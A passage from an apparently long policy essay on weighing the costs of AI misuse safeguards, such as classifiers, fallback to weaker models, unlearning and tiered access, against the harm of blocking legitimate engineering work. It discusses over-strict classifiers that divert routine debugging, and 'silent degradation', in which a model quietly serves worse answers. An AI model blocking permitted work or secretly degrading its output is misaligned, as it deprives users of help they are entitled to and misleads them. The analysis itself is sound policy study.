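For AI developers, this means a single threshold for everyone is probably wrong. An engineer tidying a web page loses little from a fallback, while one in the middle of an intrusion might lose $50,000. With $H$ at $5 million, the larger loss raises the threshold from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. But any attacker can claim to be dealing with an emergency, which is easier to fake than pancreatic cancer.

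Montazerhodjat and Lo also work backwards from the usual 2.5%, and find that it would be the best choice only for a mild disease with fewer than 25,000 patients. This suggests that the convention gives too little weight to missed cures for deadly diseases. Outsiders could similarly infer how an AI developer weighs the two harms from the requests it diverts. If the least suspicious of these have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the developer is acting as though $H$ were 9,999 times $L$. Outsiders would need a sample of requests near the boundary, because the average flagged request is more suspicious and would make the developer look less cautious than it is.

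The FDA has been slow to adopt this approach. The first design method in its new guidance is still to fix the Type I error rate, according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog.

The comparison with drug approval doesn't account for attackers, who disguise rejected requests and try again. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a study of AI in academic peer review, warns that sophisticated users may adapt to a control while ordinary users continue to suffer its false positives. If the same happens with classifiers, $M$ shrinks over time but the harm from false positives doesn't, so a threshold that was right at launch gradually becomes too strict.

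### Should a small chance of catastrophe decide the matter?

Lowering the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in a million is worth $10 million on average. That is more than the $9.5 million cost of the 90 defects and the lost work, even with each defect priced at $100,000. Developers can add that societies recover from outages, whereas a pandemic might kill millions and can't be undone. Leaving such a risk out of the comparison because nobody can measure it means assuming that it is zero.

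Critics can reply that this argument would justify blocking almost anything. Nobody can tell whether a safeguard reduces the chance of catastrophe by one in a million or one in a billion, and the second reduction is worth only $10,000. The chance may also hardly change if the attacker could use another company's model or get round the safeguard. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes, but those states are the attackers most able to evade its classifiers.

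Wiener also objects that regulators taking precautions of any kind often assume the target risk is as bad as the flimsiest evidence allows, but count side effects only when there is hard proof of them. A developer does this if it sets $H$ by imagining the worst attack and $L$ by looking up an engineer's hourly wage. Degraded engineering work can also lead to rare disasters. A vulnerability left open in OpenSSH might let a criminal into thousands of companies, and a bad repair to a power station's control software might cut power to a city.

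In cybersecurity, a small chance of disaster shouldn't settle whether to divert a request, because answering it and diverting it both carry that chance. The chance of disaster is a much stronger reason to divert requests in biology, where doing so is very unlikely to cause a pandemic. Blocking biology requests still does some harm, as Anthropic concedes with the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. But most engineers run into the cybersecurity classifiers, which the argument from catastrophe supports least.

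### Harm done and help withheld

Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. On that view, a developer whose model writes an attacker's exploit has helped cause the damage, whereas one whose model refuses to fix someone else's bug has only failed to prevent it. If this distinction is sound, prevented misuse should count for more than unrepaired defects, and weighing them equally is unfair to the developer.

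A developer can't excuse defects that the weaker model adds by saying it merely withheld help. A refusal is like a shop declining to sell a climber a rope, which it is free to do. A fallback with a notice is like selling a cheaper rope that is labelled as such, so the climber can decide whether to trust it. Silent degradation is closest to selling a rope the shop knows is frayed, which no shop should do. In both cases, the customer gets something worse than they have reason to expect.

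Misuse also involves an attacker's choice, which most people would say takes some of the blame off the developer. When a weakened model writes a faulty safety check, no attacker contributes to the damage, though an engineer did accept the code. So even someone who weighs harms by who caused them need not conclude that misuse counts for more.

Whether a refusal injures a company also depends on how much the company relies on the model. A company that has never used Fable 5 loses nothing when the model refuses a task, but one that rebuilt its maintenance around the model, with the developer's encouragement, has a better claim to be injured if help is withdrawn halfway through a repair. This distinction makes little difference to the people who use the software, since a patient whose hospital has lost its records is no better off if the fault was an old one that nobody fixed.

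### Who pays and who decides

The developer decides how strict a safeguard is, but it bears only part of the harm from either mistake. An attack using its model may bring lawsuits, bad publicity and government intervention, as the June suspension showed. Engineers who lose time can complain or take their business elsewhere, which gives the developer a reason to keep $W$ down. The people harmed by an escaped defect are usually not the developer's customers and will probably never learn which model wrote the code, so their losses are the easiest to leave out. TSA similarly says that railway and pipeline owners spend less on cybersecurity than would be best for society.

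Wiener argues that even well-intentioned organisations neglect side effects because they divide work among specialists, notice some dangers more than others, and listen to whoever complains loudest, and because studying side effects costs money. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards. That was a reasonable response to a dangerous model, but people with that job will naturally spend more time looking for missed attacks than for unrepaired bugs in other companies' software.

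Giving the decision to the government wouldn't necessarily correct this. Its intervention in June led to a classifier that made things worse for people debugging ordinary code. Anthropic now wants regulation that applies to all the leading developers, with a transparent process that gives defenders some certainty about access. It has also promised officials earlier access to test new models and their safeguards, which they could use to count false positives in incident response and routine repair as well as to look for jailbreaks.

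The people affected will disagree about the weights, whoever sets them. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that a patient dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than a drug company facing lawsuits. Their method can't determine whose view is right, but each group can enter its own weights and see the result. A developer could publish its rough values for $H$ and $L$ and invite hospitals, software maintainers and security teams to propose others. It would have to keep some details from attackers, but it could safely publish an assumption such as "a wrongly diverted repair costs $50."

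### Compared with a later release

The best defence of the wide margin is Anthropic's argument that the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months. Compared with that delay, an engineer whose request went to Opus 4.8 lost very little, and engineers gained on every task that Fable 5 completed.

The gain could easily exceed the loss. In the example, the stronger model still handles 990,000 of the million tasks. The Terminal-Bench results suggest that its failure rate on these might be about 2 percentage points lower than Opus 4.8's, which would mean 19,800 fewer failures. If 5% of those failures would have escaped notice, the release keeps about 990 defects out of production. Critics who count only the 90 extra defects leave out this larger number. The 90 come from comparing the guarded model with an unguarded one, which the public was never likely to get.

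Drug regulation offers a way to measure the harm of delay. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that each extra patient in each arm of a trial delays a working drug enough to do 0.004% of the harm of rejecting it. Their best trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients in each arm, so the delay does about 4% of that harm. The best trial for prostate cancer is more than twice as large, because waiting matters less when the disease is milder. An AI developer could likewise compare the benefit of another month of work on a classifier with the defects that a stronger model would have prevented in that month.

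This defence has limits. Compared with a delayed release, the safeguards prevent no misuse, and the developer has to count any misuse that gets past them as a harm of releasing early. The defence also applies only until the delayed release would have happened. If a better classifier was only weeks or months away in June, the comparison can't justify the same false positives in December.

Comparing a safeguard with what would otherwise have happened can also make a poor safeguard look acceptable. The alternative to the July classifier was apparently a longer suspension, and almost any safeguard would have been better for engineers than that, even one that prevented no misuse. A developer should therefore also compare its safeguard with a narrower one that it could have released on the same day. For example, Fable 5 might have launched with the same classifiers for unverified users and looser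 ones for companies that had already verified their identity.

### Protection bought per unit of harm

The five kinds of degradation differ greatly in how much they hinder attackers relative to how much they harm engineers. The table uses the closest available measurements, which come from different tests and models, so only large differences mean much.

| Kind | What attackers lose | What engineers lose |
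|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU on Yi-34B) | 20.7 points on hazardous cybersecurity questions | 38 points on introductory computer security |
| Skill left out of training (Opus 5 against Mythos 5) | 36 points on complete Firefox exploits | 0.6 points on finding faults |
| Fallback (Fable 5 to Opus 4.8) | Up to 80 points on complete Firefox exploits | 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro, but about 19 on debugging live services after the July classifier |
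| Silent degradation | Not measured | Not measured |
| Tiered access | As much as the public safeguards take from them, unless they get approval or steal it | Little for approved users; people without approval bear the full cost of the public safeguards |

Unlearning has the worst record in cybersecurity. The unlearning method RMU removed more of the knowledge defenders need from Yi-34B than of the knowledge it targeted, though newer methods may do less damage.

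Leaving out practice appears to lower exploit-writing scores by 60 points for every point lost in fault-finding, but some of that gap exists because Mythos 5 is a stronger model overall. The protection also lasted only about two months. A ratio can be good even when the total benefit is small, so a developer shouldn't choose on the ratio alone.

The fallback's value depends on what the classifier flags. If it flags only attempts to write difficult exploits, the fallback prevents a lot of harm and barely affects ordinary programmers. If it also flags debugging and log analysis, engineers lose much more, while attackers lose little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict a capability when other measures are not enough, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to do it. A fallback for exploit development meets these conditions well, but one that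 also covers debugging is not targeted enough.

Silent degradation can affect fewer requests than visible switching, only a tenth as many in the LessWrong review's example. Suppose that a visible switch costs $50 and prompts enough checking to prevent any extra defects, while a hidden switch takes no extra time but lets through 0.009 defects per answer. Ten visible switches then cost $500, and one hidden switch costs 0.009 times the average cost of a defect. The hidden design does less harm only if the average defect costs less than about $56,000. That might be true for a script that draws charts, but probably not for a payment system or a chip design.

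Unlike the rest, tiered access separates people instead of requests. In the earlier example, 1 in 100 ambiguous requests from the public was malicious, compared with 1 in 10,000 from approved users. With a threshold of 1 in 5,300, the developer should divert the public's requests and answer those from approved users. Without tiers, it would have to treat both groups the same way and would be wrong about one. Tiered access is therefore the closest of the five to a risk-superior move, provided that approval is quick and reaches the people who need it, and that stolen accounts are hard to use.

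The ranking changes for open-weight models. Anyone who runs one can remove its classifiers and ignore its access tiers, so a developer that publishes the weights can rely only on changes to the model itself. Filtering the training text looks better than unlearning in this case, because it withstood far more retraining in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments covered biology, though, and not cybersecurity.
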